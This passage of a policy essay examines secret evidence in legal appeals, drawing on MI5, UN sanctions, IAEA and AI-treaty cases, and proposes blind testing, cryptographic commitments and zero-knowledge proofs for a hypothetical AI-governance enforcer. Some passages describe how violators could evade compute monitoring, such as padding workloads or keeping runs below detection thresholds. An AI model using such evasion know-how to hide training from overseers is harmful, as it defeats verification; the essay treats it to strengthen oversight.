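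Candour should cover an agency's policies as well as the facts of a case. In May 2024 MI5 told the tribunal that it could not reveal an informer's status to Beth even in private, but it didn't mention its written guidance on when staff could reveal such information, including to journalists. An enforcer that says it never discloses its sensors to anyone should have to produce any internal rules that allow exceptions.

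### Checking the originals

Original records let a court check a statement without relying on anyone's honesty. Singh wants the tribunal and its lawyers to ask whether records made at the time support what an agency says, and whether anything contradicts it. But CSIS used to destroy officers' notes once they had written a report, so judges read summaries that nobody could compare with the originals. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Canada held, in a case brought by Adil Charkaoui, that CSIS must keep the notes.

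For a power sensor, the originals would include the raw readings, the calibration history and every version of the analysis. A special advocate would still need an expert to interpret them. But the raw data might show that the sensor's clock was a month out, which might not be apparent from a report stating that the site had been busy in March.

### Inspectors who arrive unannounced

The tribunal can also ask IPCO to check an agency's claims in person. It did so after a police force said it had searched its records and found nothing relevant. Inspectors went to the force's offices, interviewed staff, examined the records and reported back. The tribunal now says it will consider such inspections in cases like Beth's, without warning where appropriate. An unannounced visit gives nobody time to delete files, and the possibility of one gives agencies a reason to search properly the first time.

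The Agent X case also exposes a weakness in this remedy. IPCO's inspectors found the crucial document, but they had reviewed only records, and MI5 then had more than a year to argue them out of a correct conclusion. MI5 never told the High Court that the commissioner disagreed with its evidence. Inspectors who find a document that contradicts sworn evidence should therefore be able to tell the court immediately, before the agency replies. They should also be able to question outsiders, since a call to De Simone in 2022 could have ended the deception two years earlier.

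An inspector's questions could reveal the detection method, as a special advocate's could. In the data-centre case, the inspector could reduce that risk by visiting the building next door instead of the operator, or by asking about the cables during a routine safety check.

### Comparing cases

The passport error would have been easy to find if somebody had been responsible for looking. A court could employ a small security-cleared staff, independent of the enforcer, to index the factual claims in every closed case and look for contradictions between them. They would never meet an appellant, so the main reason for the taint check wouldn't apply to them. But spies would want to steal an index of so many secrets, so the court might have to keep it on computers with no outside connection.

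Comparing files reveals an error only when the files disagree. The databases that copied Ibrahim's listing would all have agreed, because every entry came from one badly completed form. If an enforcer's dozen reports of training runs at the northern site all depend on the same miswired sensor, a search for inconsistencies will find none.

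## Secret intelligence in international enforcement

A reviewer can check a closed file against the original records only if they can obtain them. A British judge can order MI5 to produce its notes, but an international court or agency mostly works with what governments choose to lend it, and those governments can attach conditions or take the material back.

A global enforcer could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the power sensor in the data-centre case belongs to a government, which gave the guardian AI the March readings on condition that nobody else would see them. The AI may be willing to show them to a judge, but it has promised not to.

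### Evidence that belongs to someone else

A security clearance is one government's decision to trust a person, and no clearance is valid everywhere. A special advocate who had to read files from five governments would need the approval of all five. If each government accepted 40% of candidates and chose independently, all five would accept about one candidate in a hundred. Rival governments would probably agree on even fewer, since Beijing would distrust a lawyer who had spent years on secret cases for Washington.

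Intelligence agencies also share material under "originator control", which bars the recipient from passing it on without the supplier's consent. A similar promise nearly prevented the first trial at the International Criminal Court, of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of using child soldiers. Prosecutors had obtained more than 200 documents, mostly from the United Nations, by promising to keep them confidential. Some might have helped Lubanga's defence, but the prosecutors couldn't show them to his lawyers or, in many cases, even to the judges. The judges halted the case in June 2008 and let it go ahead that November, after the suppliers agreed to let the judges read the documents. They convicted Lubanga in 2012.

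Having to disclose a secret or lose the case discourages a government from excessive secrecy only when both the secret and the case are its own. In Lubanga's case, the prosecutor risked losing because the suppliers of the evidence kept it secret. An enforcer that relies on evidence from others could reduce this problem by punishing on the basis of a government's intelligence only if that government had agreed, before any accusation, to give the accused a minimum gist. Otherwise, it could use the intelligence only to decide where to look.

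The appellant may also be a state, which makes disclosing any gist of the secret evidence more dangerous. A state's intelligence service can investigate how the enforcer learned of a violation and set traps for informers. It might tell each of ten suspects a different false start date for a secret training run, then see which date appears in the accusation. A state is also better placed than a company to defend itself, since it may have satellites, scientists and spies of its own.

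### Eleven years on a UN list

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations that it links to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. Every country must freeze their money and stop them from travelling. A government proposes a name to a committee of the Council's fifteen members, and the committee adds it if no member objects. Nobody warns the person first, because a warning would give them time to move the money.

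Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went through almost every stage of this system. The United States froze his assets on 12 October 2001, a month after the attacks on New York and Washington. The UN committee listed him five days later, and the European Union froze his assets in its member states within days. Nobody gave him the evidence, and he could not appeal to the UN himself.

Kadi challenged the European freeze. He lost in 2005 because the lower EU court thought it had very little power to review a measure that the Security Council required. In September 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed, holding in *Kadi I* that the EU must respect fundamental rights even when carrying out a UN decision. The EU could freeze his money without warning, but it had to tell him the reasons afterwards so that he could answer them and a court could review them. Because the EU had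 never done so, the court annulled the freeze, but left it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

The European Commission then obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and listed him again. In the summary, the committee alleged that he had founded a charity with links to al-Qaeda and hired a man with similar links to run its European offices. It also alleged that he had been a major shareholder in a Bosnian bank where people might have planned an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia, and had owned Albanian firms that passed money to extremists. Kadi denied supporting terrorism and answered each point.

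In *Kadi II* (2013), the Court of Justice found all of these allegations specific enough to answer except the claim about Albania, which named neither the firms nor the extremists and gave no dates. One well-supported allegation would have been enough to justify the listing, but the EU had no evidence for any of them because the UN committee had given it only the summary. The judges ruled for Kadi, saying that a court must decide on what it has if the authorities can't or won't produce their evidence.

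The gist was therefore mostly adequate, but the body that imposed the punishment couldn't support it with evidence. An enforcer that accepted a government's one-page summary of the March readings would have the same problem, because its judge could give the operator a clear accusation but couldn't check whether it was true.

The UN committee had removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, before the 2013 judgment, after a review by an official called the Ombudsperson. Kadi had been on the list for almost eleven years.

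### The essence of the grounds

The Court of Justice set a minimum for disclosure in *ZZ* (2013), a month before *Kadi II*. ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived in Britain for fifteen years with his British wife and their children. After he travelled to Algeria in 2005, the Home Secretary barred him from returning. SIAC upheld the ban and gave most of its reasons in a closed judgment.

The Court of Justice held that a person in ZZ's position must always be told "the essence of the grounds" for the decision. The evidence can stay secret if disclosing it would endanger people or reveal how investigators work, but the government has to prove that disclosure would harm security. This is close to the British duty to give a gist, but British law guaranteed no gist in immigration cases like ZZ's. Because he was French as well as Algerian, ZZ had better protection than he would have had with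 Algerian nationality alone.

Since late 2016 the General Court, the lower EU court that hears most sanctions cases first, has had a closed procedure. A party can submit secret material to the judges, who decide whether it is relevant and whether it needs to be confidential. If it is relevant but not confidential, the party must either show it to the other side or stop relying on it. If it is confidential, the judges look for a way to let the other side respond, such as giving it a summary. As a last resort they can rely on material the other side has never seen, but only as far as strictly necessary, and they must take into account that the other side has not been able to respond to it. The procedure does not involve special advocates.

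The instruction to allow for evidence that one side could not answer is sensible, and an enforcer's court could copy it, but governments have hardly used the procedure. They may be reluctant to send intelligence to a court whose judges come from 27 countries. They may also leave their best evidence out of a case long before it reaches a judge.

That seems to have happened to five Iranian shipping executives whom Britain proposed for EU sanctions in 2011. The Court of Appeal's *R (Sarkandi & Others) v Secretary of State* (2015) describes how British officials prepared the proposal. Every EU government had to agree to each name, but governments often couldn't share sensitive material because the process had no way to protect it. British officials therefore met over several weeks to agree on an unclassified text. The only case against Ahmad Sarkandi that other governments saw was that he was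 "IRISL's financial director as of 2011". IRISL was Iran's main shipping line. Sarkandi said that he had never held that post and had retired before the EU listed him.

The General Court annulled the listings in December 2013, mainly because the EU hadn't shown that the shipping line itself had supported nuclear proliferation. The executives had meanwhile sued in London over Britain's decision to propose them for sanctions. The British government said it had evidence to justify the proposals but couldn't disclose it without seriously harming national security, and the Court of Appeal let it seek a closed procedure. Neither the General Court judges nor the governments that voted for the sanctions saw this evidence, so they couldn't assess how strong it was.

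### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the office of Ombudsperson in December 2009, largely in response to *Kadi I* and similar criticism. The Ombudsperson reviews requests for removal from the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list. People on the UN's other sanctions lists have only a weaker procedure.

At first the Ombudsperson could not make recommendations. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep the person listed or a member refers the question to the Security Council. No one seems to have used either route to overturn a recommendation. The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, so a person can succeed without proving that the original decision was wrong.

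The case of Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman whom the committee removed from its list in 2025, illustrates the timetable. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025), the committee received his request on 28 December 2023. The Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, spent six months gathering information from governments, then four months on the stage that includes dialogue with the petitioner. He submitted his report on 28 October 2024 and presented it on 23 December. The committee removed Dumont 60 days later, almost 14 months after his request. Dumont received an edited copy of the report the following month.

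The Ombudsperson collects information from governments before interviewing the petitioner, and so can ask questions based on secret material. A British special advocate would need permission to do that. If an Ombudsperson handled the data-centre appeal, he could study the power readings and then ask the operator about its neighbours, its cables and its work in March. Confidentiality conditions set by the government that supplied the readings might still rule out some questions.

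By March 2025 the Ombudsperson's office had 22 agreements or arrangements with governments on access to classified information, and one more for a special case. But the UN has 193 members, and the Ombudsperson can't force any of them to cooperate. In one of the three cases that ended in the preceding six months, a state didn't reply. A government without a signed agreement can still share secrets, but it has less assurance about how the office will handle them.

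The office had completed 105 cases by then, and the committee had granted 72 requests and refused 33, a success rate of 69%. That rate is far higher than most appellants against secret evidence can expect. It doesn't mean that 69% of listings are mistaken, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply, and some who succeeded may have belonged on the list once and changed since. Companies and organisations rarely apply. Of the 112 requests the office had accepted, 104 came from individuals, six from organisations, and two from an individual applying together with associated organisations.

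Malanjum considers in-person interviews essential for judging whether a petitioner is credible. During the UN's cash shortage, he had to cancel one because the office couldn't pay for the trip, and the committee gave him two more months. His contract also depended on budget approval. The Secretary-General had reappointed him until February 2027, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024), but he resigned in March 2025, effective that October. A judge whose job and travel depended on the institution under review would be in a similarly weak position.

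Outsiders also learn little about why people win. One government suggested publishing the Ombudsperson's full report whenever the committee removes someone. Malanjum wanted more transparency without making governments less willing to share information in later cases.

The system still has no court, and a United Nations special rapporteur who assessed the office noted frequent criticism of the lack of independent judicial review. A powerful petitioner may not need a review at all. In November 2025 the Security Council itself removed Syria's new president and his interior minister from the list. *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*, a notice on a Maltese government site, reports that delegates welcomed efforts to help Syria's economy recover. Economic recovery may have been a good reason to remove them, but it had little to do with the evidence against either man, and an ordinary person with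 the same file couldn't have used it.

### Nuclear inspectors and other people's secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for the purposes they have declared. It has inspectors and laboratories but no spies. For decades it mainly inspected sites that governments had declared, and it missed most of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then began to use much more intelligence from its member states.

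North Korea was an early test of using national intelligence in international inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency's own samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had admitted. In February 1993 the agency's governing board saw American satellite photographs of two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste, and it asked North Korea to let inspectors in. North Korea refused, objecting to the use of a hostile country's intelligence, and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sites probably did hold the waste, but North Korea was also right that an enemy was choosing where inspectors would look.

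The International Atomic Energy Agency can catch bad intelligence if it receives the actual documents. In February 2003 the United States gave it papers that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, a claim American and British officials had treated as credible. The agency's experts established within days that the papers were forgeries, mostly by checking them against public information. One letter, dated 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The agency told the Security Council in March, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

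Iran had less opportunity to find such mistakes. From 2005 the United States and other countries gave the agency access to material about what the agency called the "alleged studies". The material seemed to show Iranian work on high explosives, uranium conversion, and redesigning a missile to carry a nuclear warhead. The agency asked Iran to explain. It could show Iranian officials some of the material on a screen, but the countries that supplied it wouldn't let the agency hand over copies. The agency had seen other documents without being allowed to keep them, and couldn't show those to Iran at all.

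Iran complained that it was being asked to answer documents it wasn't allowed to have. In 2008 it replied at length, calling the documents forgeries and pointing out that they lacked official stamps and secrecy markings. It accepted that some of the details were accurate but said they concerned civilian or conventional military work. The agency told its board that the restrictions on sharing the documents made the discussions harder, and asked the suppliers to relax them.

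Iran's complaint about procedure was justified, even though its denial seems to have been largely false. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, with some activity afterwards. A guilty state can ask for documents to find the spy who copied them, but an innocent state would also have asked, because nobody can examine a document's paper, ink or electronic history from a brief look at it on a screen. The Niger letters show that such requests can matter.

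By 2011 the agency was relying on information from more than ten countries as well as its own work, and it considered the information credible partly because the sources agreed. But agreement means little if the sources all rely on a single one, as in the Agent X case, and this may happen because intelligence services trade reports with each other. To rule this out, the agency would need to know where each report came from, which is usually what suppliers least want to reveal. It can also look for new evidence by inspecting the site.

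### Does secrecy bring in more intelligence?

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson think international bodies should get better at keeping secrets. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they argue that governments often know about violations and would like to expose them, but stay silent to protect their sources and methods. These governments can report violations if an agency is able to use their intelligence without sharing it with other members.

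Carnegie and Carson collected data on the intelligence that governments disclosed to the IAEA, and studied every known case of a country suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. They found that after the agency strengthened its protection of secrets, governments shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) extends the argument to war crimes tribunals and to trade and investment disputes, where the secrets often belong to companies.

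The pattern fits the theory, but the cause is hard to isolate. The agency improved its handling of secrets around the time the Cold War ended, Iraq's programme came to light and inspectors gained wider powers. Any of these could have led governments to share more or discouraged new secret facilities. The theory is still plausible, because an agency that leaked its sources would presumably lose them.

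More intelligence doesn't necessarily make enforcement fairer, as Carnegie and Carson acknowledge. Only some states have spy satellites and large intelligence services, and those states choose which violations to report. Suppose ten countries secretly break a rule, and five of them are allies of the country with the best satellites. That country reports only the other five. Every accusation is true, so all five appeals fail, but the allies escape punishment because they were never reported.

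A judge who hears one appeal at a time can't see this bias, and neither can an appellant who doesn't know which country supplied the evidence. An enforcer could make it easier to detect by publishing how many tips it receives about each region and how many it pursues, without naming the suppliers. It could also inspect some sites at random. A guardian AI with its own sensors everywhere would depend less on powerful states for evidence, although whoever decided where to put the sensors would gain some of the same influence.

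### Proposals for agreements on AI

Recent proposals for international rules on AI also rely on national intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed of these, a draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would carry it out.

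*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check whether states are complying. Several use security features in chips or devices attached to chips, and the last is national intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for the harder problem of enforcing a ban on certain kinds of research.

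| | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Scher |
|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | A main source of information | A useful layer, but hard for third parties to verify | One of the likely best ways to find secret projects |
| Confidential handling | The technical body protects secrets but passes everything to the US and China | Perhaps publish some methods and hide others | Automated review could give inspectors only the relevant findings |
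| Inspections | Need the agreement of the whole Executive Council | Mainly devices in data centres, plus interviews | International warrants and short-notice visits |
| The accused's response | Acknowledge within 36 hours and clarify within 5 days | Refusing to cooperate could count as a sign of guilt | The home state may oversee interviews |
| Appeal | None in the articles on disputes and protective actions | Institutional design is not the focus | None |

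Under the draft treaty, the technical body "does not filter or withhold information" from the United States or China. This rule would probably discourage the sharing it depends on. If American intelligence learned of a hidden Chinese data centre from an engineer who works there, and the United States reported it to the technical body, the rule as written would send the report to China. The United States would therefore either not report it or remove everything that might identify the engineer. A smaller country would have the same problem with both powers. Scher and colleagues want the body to reassure intelligence services that their methods are safe, and mention originator control as a model, but the body can't promise both originator control and unfiltered access.

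The same conflict affects whistleblowers. The draft requires the technical body to protect their identities, offers them asylum and forbids retaliation. The draft would need an explicit exception to the unfiltered-access rule to provide these protections to whistleblowers at American or Chinese laboratories.

Information could also pass from inspectors to intelligence services. In 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A state that expects inspectors' findings to reach two foreign intelligence services has an innocent reason to refuse inspections. Baker and colleagues point out that verifiers could treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as in nuclear arms control. That makes sense when inspectors ask to see a declared site, but it would be much less fair if an accused state refused because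 nobody would tell it why it was under suspicion.

Under the draft treaty, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. Inspectors can visit a country at most 20 times a year, and both the accused state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China can each veto an inspection of their own sites, while other countries have no veto unless they join the Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. No country has ever used that right, as Scher notes, so nobody knows how well it would work.

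When one state raises a concern about another, the draft requires the accused state to clarify within five days. It doesn't require the accuser to disclose any evidence, or even the essence of the grounds. The Council "provides appropriate information", but the draft doesn't say how much of it the accused would receive. Five days may be enough to explain a known data centre's work in March, but it would be very little time to answer a claim as vague as the ones in Sarkandi's case. A state also can't easily prove that it has no secret data centre anywhere.

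If the Council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions, demand that the state give up its AI hardware, or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes. A state can also take protective action on its own if it has "credible evidence" of an attempt to build a superintelligence. It must publish the action's purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but it need not publish the evidence. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence, so an accused state would gain little by proving that it had some other purpose.

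The Council reviews each protective action afterwards and can penalise one that was unnecessary or disproportionate. That might deter careless attacks, but it wouldn't rebuild a data centre bombed because of a forged document. Scher and colleagues mention the International Court of Justice only when discussing the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. The argument for keeping courts out is that an appeal could take years, and Scher and colleagues believe an unlawful training run might lead to human extinction. That is a reason to let the Council halt a run before an appeal, but it doesn't explain why a state should have no appeal after the run has stopped.

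Secret evidence may matter even more for a ban on research. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to work out about half of the technical innovations behind two well-known AI models. No known method can reliably find every computer cluster that small, so the authorities would rely heavily on informers, intercepted messages and perhaps undercover stings. A researcher caught in a sting might say that the undercover agent proposed the illegal project and did most of the persuading. To test that defence, someone on the researcher's side would have to see the evidence of how the agent behaved.

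Scher does suggest one useful safeguard: an international judge, accepted by the host country, would approve search warrants. The judge would examine the evidence before a search, when the suspect can't yet respond. The same judge, or a second one chosen in the same way, could also hear the case afterwards. This would partly solve the clearance problem, because governments would agree on a few judges in advance instead of vetting a new advocate for every dispute.

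Scher also warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression, but doesn't say how an accused researcher could contest the evidence. The draft treaty's dispute procedure is open only to states, so the data-centre operator would have to persuade its own government to take up its case. That government might abandon one company rather than quarrel with the United States or China.

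## Proving a violation without revealing the detection method

An appeal doesn't need a closed hearing if the enforcer can prove the violation with evidence that anyone may see. In the data-centre case, the enforcer has several alternatives to presenting the power sensor's readings openly. It can treat the sensor's alarm as a tip and collect other evidence. It can let outsiders measure how often the sensor is wrong. It can also use cryptography to show that it applied a fixed rule to the readings, while keeping both secret.

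| Approach | What it proves | What it reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent confirmation | That the operator broke the rule | That the enforcer had some reason to visit, or chose the site at random | Inspections, and lost cases when no open evidence survives |
| Blind testing | How often the detector is wrong on the test cases | Error rates, which may hint at weak spots | Thousands of realistic test cases |
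| Cryptographic commitment | That the enforcer fixed its rule before the case arose | Almost nothing | Very little |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the fixed rule gives this result on the recorded data | The result | Computing time, from seconds to hours |

### Treating the alarm as a tip

In independent confirmation, the enforcer uses a secret method to decide where to look, then proves the violation with separate evidence it can disclose. Suppose a secret sensor flags an operator's northern site. The enforcer requests the site's March bill from the electricity company and records of computing jobs from the operator, and sends inspectors.

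The site has 10,000 chips and March has 744 hours, so the chips could supply 7.44 million chip-hours. The bill shows that they ran at nearly full power all month. The operator's records list 124 weather forecasts, each using every chip for six hours, which would account for the whole month. The inspectors pick five forecasts at random and rerun them on the same chips, and each finishes in four hours. At that speed, the 124 forecasts needed only 4.96 million chip-hours, which leaves 2.48 million unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the unexplained chip-hours are enough for about 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a large training run.

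Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this approach "compute accounting". The operator can see all the evidence and respond to it. For example, the operator might show that a cooling fault slowed the chips in March, or that it ran many forecasts twice. If the sensor had measured the building next door, the inspectors would probably find that the operator's records added up, and the enforcer could close the case without revealing the sensor.

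A guilty operator could pad its weather model with useless calculations so that each forecast really takes six hours. Baker and colleagues list detecting such padding as an unsolved research problem. Rerunning an operator's work can also expose trade secrets, so Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it in a data centre that both sides trust, though they admit this is "a tall order" between rival states. The evidence may also be gone before anyone arrives, because a firm can delete a trained model in minutes. If the enforcer finds no evidence it can disclose, it may have to drop the case to protect its sensor.

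A visit can also suggest to a violator that the enforcer already suspected it. Suppose five of 100 sites are breaking the rule and the sensor flags two of them. The enforcer visits those two, along with 18 of the other 98 chosen at random to hide which were flagged. The random visits will catch about 0.55 violators on average (18 × 3/98), so a violator who is caught can infer a 78% chance that the visit wasn't random (2 out of 2.55). More random visits would lower that figure, but inspectors cost money. The violator still wouldn't know whether a sensor, an employee or an intercepted message had prompted the visit.

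### When confirmation hides how a case began

Independent confirmation can be used to deceive people about how a case began. Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side* (2018) defines "parallel construction" as deliberately concealing the true origin of evidence by creating another explanation for how the authorities found it. In one of its hypothetical examples, a secret surveillance programme identifies a suspect in Dallas. A police officer follows the suspect's car until the driver commits a traffic offence, then pulls the car over and asks questions. The government later pretends that the investigation began with the traffic stop.

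American judges normally exclude evidence that the authorities found through an illegal search. They make exceptions, for instance when investigators also had an independent lawful source. But a defendant who believes the case began with a traffic stop has no reason to ask about an earlier search, so no judge decides whether the search was legal or whether an exception applies. The authorities also lose one of their main reasons to obey the law.

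From the 1990s until 2013, the US Drug Enforcement Administration required phone companies to hand over records of all calls on their networks from the United States to countries that the agency linked to drugs. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), the agency told investigators to keep the resulting analysis out of court papers and obtain the information again by other means, such as a subpoena for one suspect's phone records. The review found that the agency had never comprehensively analysed whether the bulk collection was lawful, although published court decisions suggested grounds for challenging it. Defendants were best placed to bring that challenge, but they didn't know that the programme existed.

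The inspector general still saw nothing inherently wrong with obtaining the evidence a second time, and compared it to checking a confidential tip through ordinary police work. Human Rights Watch wants the government to ban parallel construction altogether, but its definition, unlike the inspector general's, requires a cover story, so the two disagree less than it seems. The inspector general also insisted that investigators must not use the practice to avoid disclosures the law requires. Training materials saying that some of the secret analysis could not be shared even with prosecutors, who can't consider whether the defence should have a document they don't know about, troubled the inspector general too.

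Nobody outside government knows how common the cover stories are, because a successful one does not show up in the court file. Human Rights Watch examined records from 95 relevant cases and thought the practice might occur daily. The DEA denied misusing the practice, and the inspector general did not verify the denial.

Courts have begun to deal with the same problem in facial recognition, which police often describe as only a source of leads. In *State v. Miles*, a murder case, New Jersey police ran a suspect's Instagram photograph through a database, and the software returned several possible matches. Knapp (2026), in *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use*, reports that some ranked above the defendant, Tybear Miles, in one of the searches. Prosecutors didn't plan to mention the software at trial, but the court unanimously ruled in June 2026 that they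 must still tell the defence which tools the police had used and how. The defence could use this information to point to another suspect, or to question witnesses who identified Miles only after the software had. The court did not order the state to release the source code, which a defendant can get only by showing a particular need for it.

An Ohio judge had earlier excluded the alleged murder weapon from evidence in another case. According to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*, the police had found the gun with a search warrant but hadn't told the judge who issued the warrant that facial recognition had led them to the suspect. Prosecutors appealed.

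A guardian AI could follow the New Jersey court's distinction between the use of a tool and its inner workings. It could refuse to tell any operator why it chose a site, as long as it never claimed that a targeted visit was random. But it should always tell the judge what prompted the visit, even if the inspectors later found overwhelming open evidence, because the detection method may have been illegal, or the sensor may have flagged four sites equally strongly and the enforcer inspected only the one whose owner had criticised it. A special advocate could raise either point without revealing the sensor to the operator.

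If the detection method was illegal, the judge has to decide what to do with the evidence it led to. Excluding the evidence would deter the enforcer from using illegal methods but might free a dangerous violator. For the most serious violations, a judge might stop the run, refuse to impose any further penalty, and punish the enforcer separately.

### Testing a detector without opening it

If the open evidence has disappeared, the enforcer may have only the sensor's reading to show what happened. A judge might reasonably give that reading some weight if outsiders had measured how often the sensor is right.

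In a blind test, an independent panel arranges real training runs and innocent workloads, such as weather models, without telling the enforcer which are which. The detector classifies each one. The panel then checks the answers and publishes the error rates, but not the detector's design.

Suppose the detector raises no false alarms in 3,000 innocent trials. Its true false alarm rate could still be above zero. If that rate were q, and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be

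(1 − q)<sup>3000</sup>

This chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.001. The panel can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. When there are no false alarms, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate limit. One false alarm in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

An enforcer that checks 100,000 innocent loads a month with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would wrongly flag 100 of them. To show that the rate was at most 1 in 100,000, the panel would need about 300,000 innocent trials without a false alarm. The panel could probably replay that many recordings through the software, but it couldn't arrange that many real loads for a physical sensor.

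Forensic scientists have used similar tests on people. In a study published in 2011, researchers from the FBI and a contractor gave 169 fingerprint examiners pairs of prints, knowing which pairs came from the same finger. The examiners wrongly declared a match in about 0.1% of the comparisons between different people's fingers, and wrongly ruled out a match in about 7.5% of those from the same finger. The researchers could measure these error rates without knowing how each examiner reached a decision. But the examiners were volunteers who knew they were taking part in a test, so they may have been more careful than usual.

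Machines can also behave differently under test. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to cheat in emissions tests. The panel should therefore mix its test loads with ordinary ones at real data centres, so that neither the detector nor the enforcer's staff can distinguish them.

### Why the test may not match the real cases

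A good score is weak evidence about the operator's case if most of the 3,000 innocent loads were easy ones, such as web servers, and few were large weather models.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the panel took 100 recordings at each of 30 sites. If false alarms come from wiring faults, every recording at a badly wired site would be wrong, so the 3,000 recordings amount to only 30 independent tests. With no faults in 30 installations, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 1 in 10, so the trials could easily have missed the kind of wiring fault in the data-centre case.

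A panel can test a detector only against disguises it has thought of. Violators may later invent new ones, and the detector could then miss more violations while its published score stayed the same. It could also raise more false alarms if chip makers changed how their products use power. The panel would have to repeat the test every few months with new loads.

Publishing more detailed results helps an innocent operator but may also help a guilty one. The operator would like a separate error rate for weather models. But if the panel also published detection rates by size, and reported that the detector missed half of all training runs below five megawatts, violators would know to keep their runs below that size. The panel could publish false alarm rates by type of load and give the detailed detection rates only to judges and special advocates.

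Kroll and colleagues point out that testers generally learn more if they can examine the software's code. They cite a study of online advertising in which researchers showed that changing a user's stated gender affected which job advertisements appeared, but couldn't identify the mechanism from outside or tell whether the result would hold more widely. A panel with security clearance could therefore examine the detector in confidence, use what it learned to design harder tests, and publish only the test results.

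### Sealing the rule before using it

A blind test doesn't show that the enforcer used the tested detector in March. The enforcer might have tested a careful version of the detector, then quietly lowered the threshold for an operator it disliked. It can rule this out with a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope.

On 1 January the enforcer feeds the file containing its detection rule, along with a long random number, into a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short string of digits. It publishes the string, perhaps in a newspaper so that everyone can agree on the date. When the operator appeals in June, the enforcer gives the judge the file and the random number. The judge repeats the calculation. If the result matches the January string, the rule hasn't changed, because a good hash function makes it practically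 impossible to find a second file that produces the same string.

The random number keeps outsiders from guessing what the enforcer sealed. If the enforcer sealed a threshold between 1 and 1,000 without the random number, anyone could calculate all 1,000 possible strings and see which one matched.

An enforcer could still cheat by sealing 1,000 different thresholds and later opening whichever one suited it. The rules should therefore allow only one active commitment at a time, recorded in a numbered public list. The enforcer could also seal a meaningless file or refuse to open the file it sealed. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then punish the enforcer and assume the worst about what the file contained.

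Commitments are so easy to make that an enforcer could seal much more than its rule. It could seal each month's readings as they arrive, which would stop it from inventing new readings after an operator appealed. It could also seal a note of every tip before sending inspectors, so that a judge could later check what prompted a visit. This would make it much harder for the enforcer to make up an innocent explanation.

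### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

A commitment convinces the judge, who gets to open it, but the operator and the public have to trust the judge's account of what was inside. A zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographers invented in 1985, can convince them directly because it shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret.

The idea is easiest to picture with physical objects. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a nuclear warhead due for dismantling is real. The inspector trusts that a reference warhead is real and must check whether the other one matches it, without learning the design of either.

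The inspector sends neutrons through the warhead to a grid of detectors behind it. The counts would normally form an image of the inside. To prevent this, the warhead's owner secretly preloads the detectors with the opposite of that image. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach the first detector, the owner preloads that detector with a count of 700, and if 100 would reach the second, the owner preloads it with 900. After the test every detector reads about 1,000, so the inspector sees a blank picture. A fake that let 500 neutrons reach the first detector would produce a reading of about 1,200 there.

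Because the owner might load the detectors to suit a fake, the owner prepares two sets that are supposed to be identical, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the other. A set designed for the fake has a 50% chance of ending up behind the reference warhead and spoiling its blank picture. A cheat would go undetected through ten rounds about once in 1,000 attempts.

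Physicists demonstrated the method in 2016 with small steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads. The method works only if the reference is genuine. If the owner supplied a fake as the reference and an identical fake for comparison, the pictures would be blank. Inspectors might reduce that risk by choosing a reference at random from missiles on active duty.

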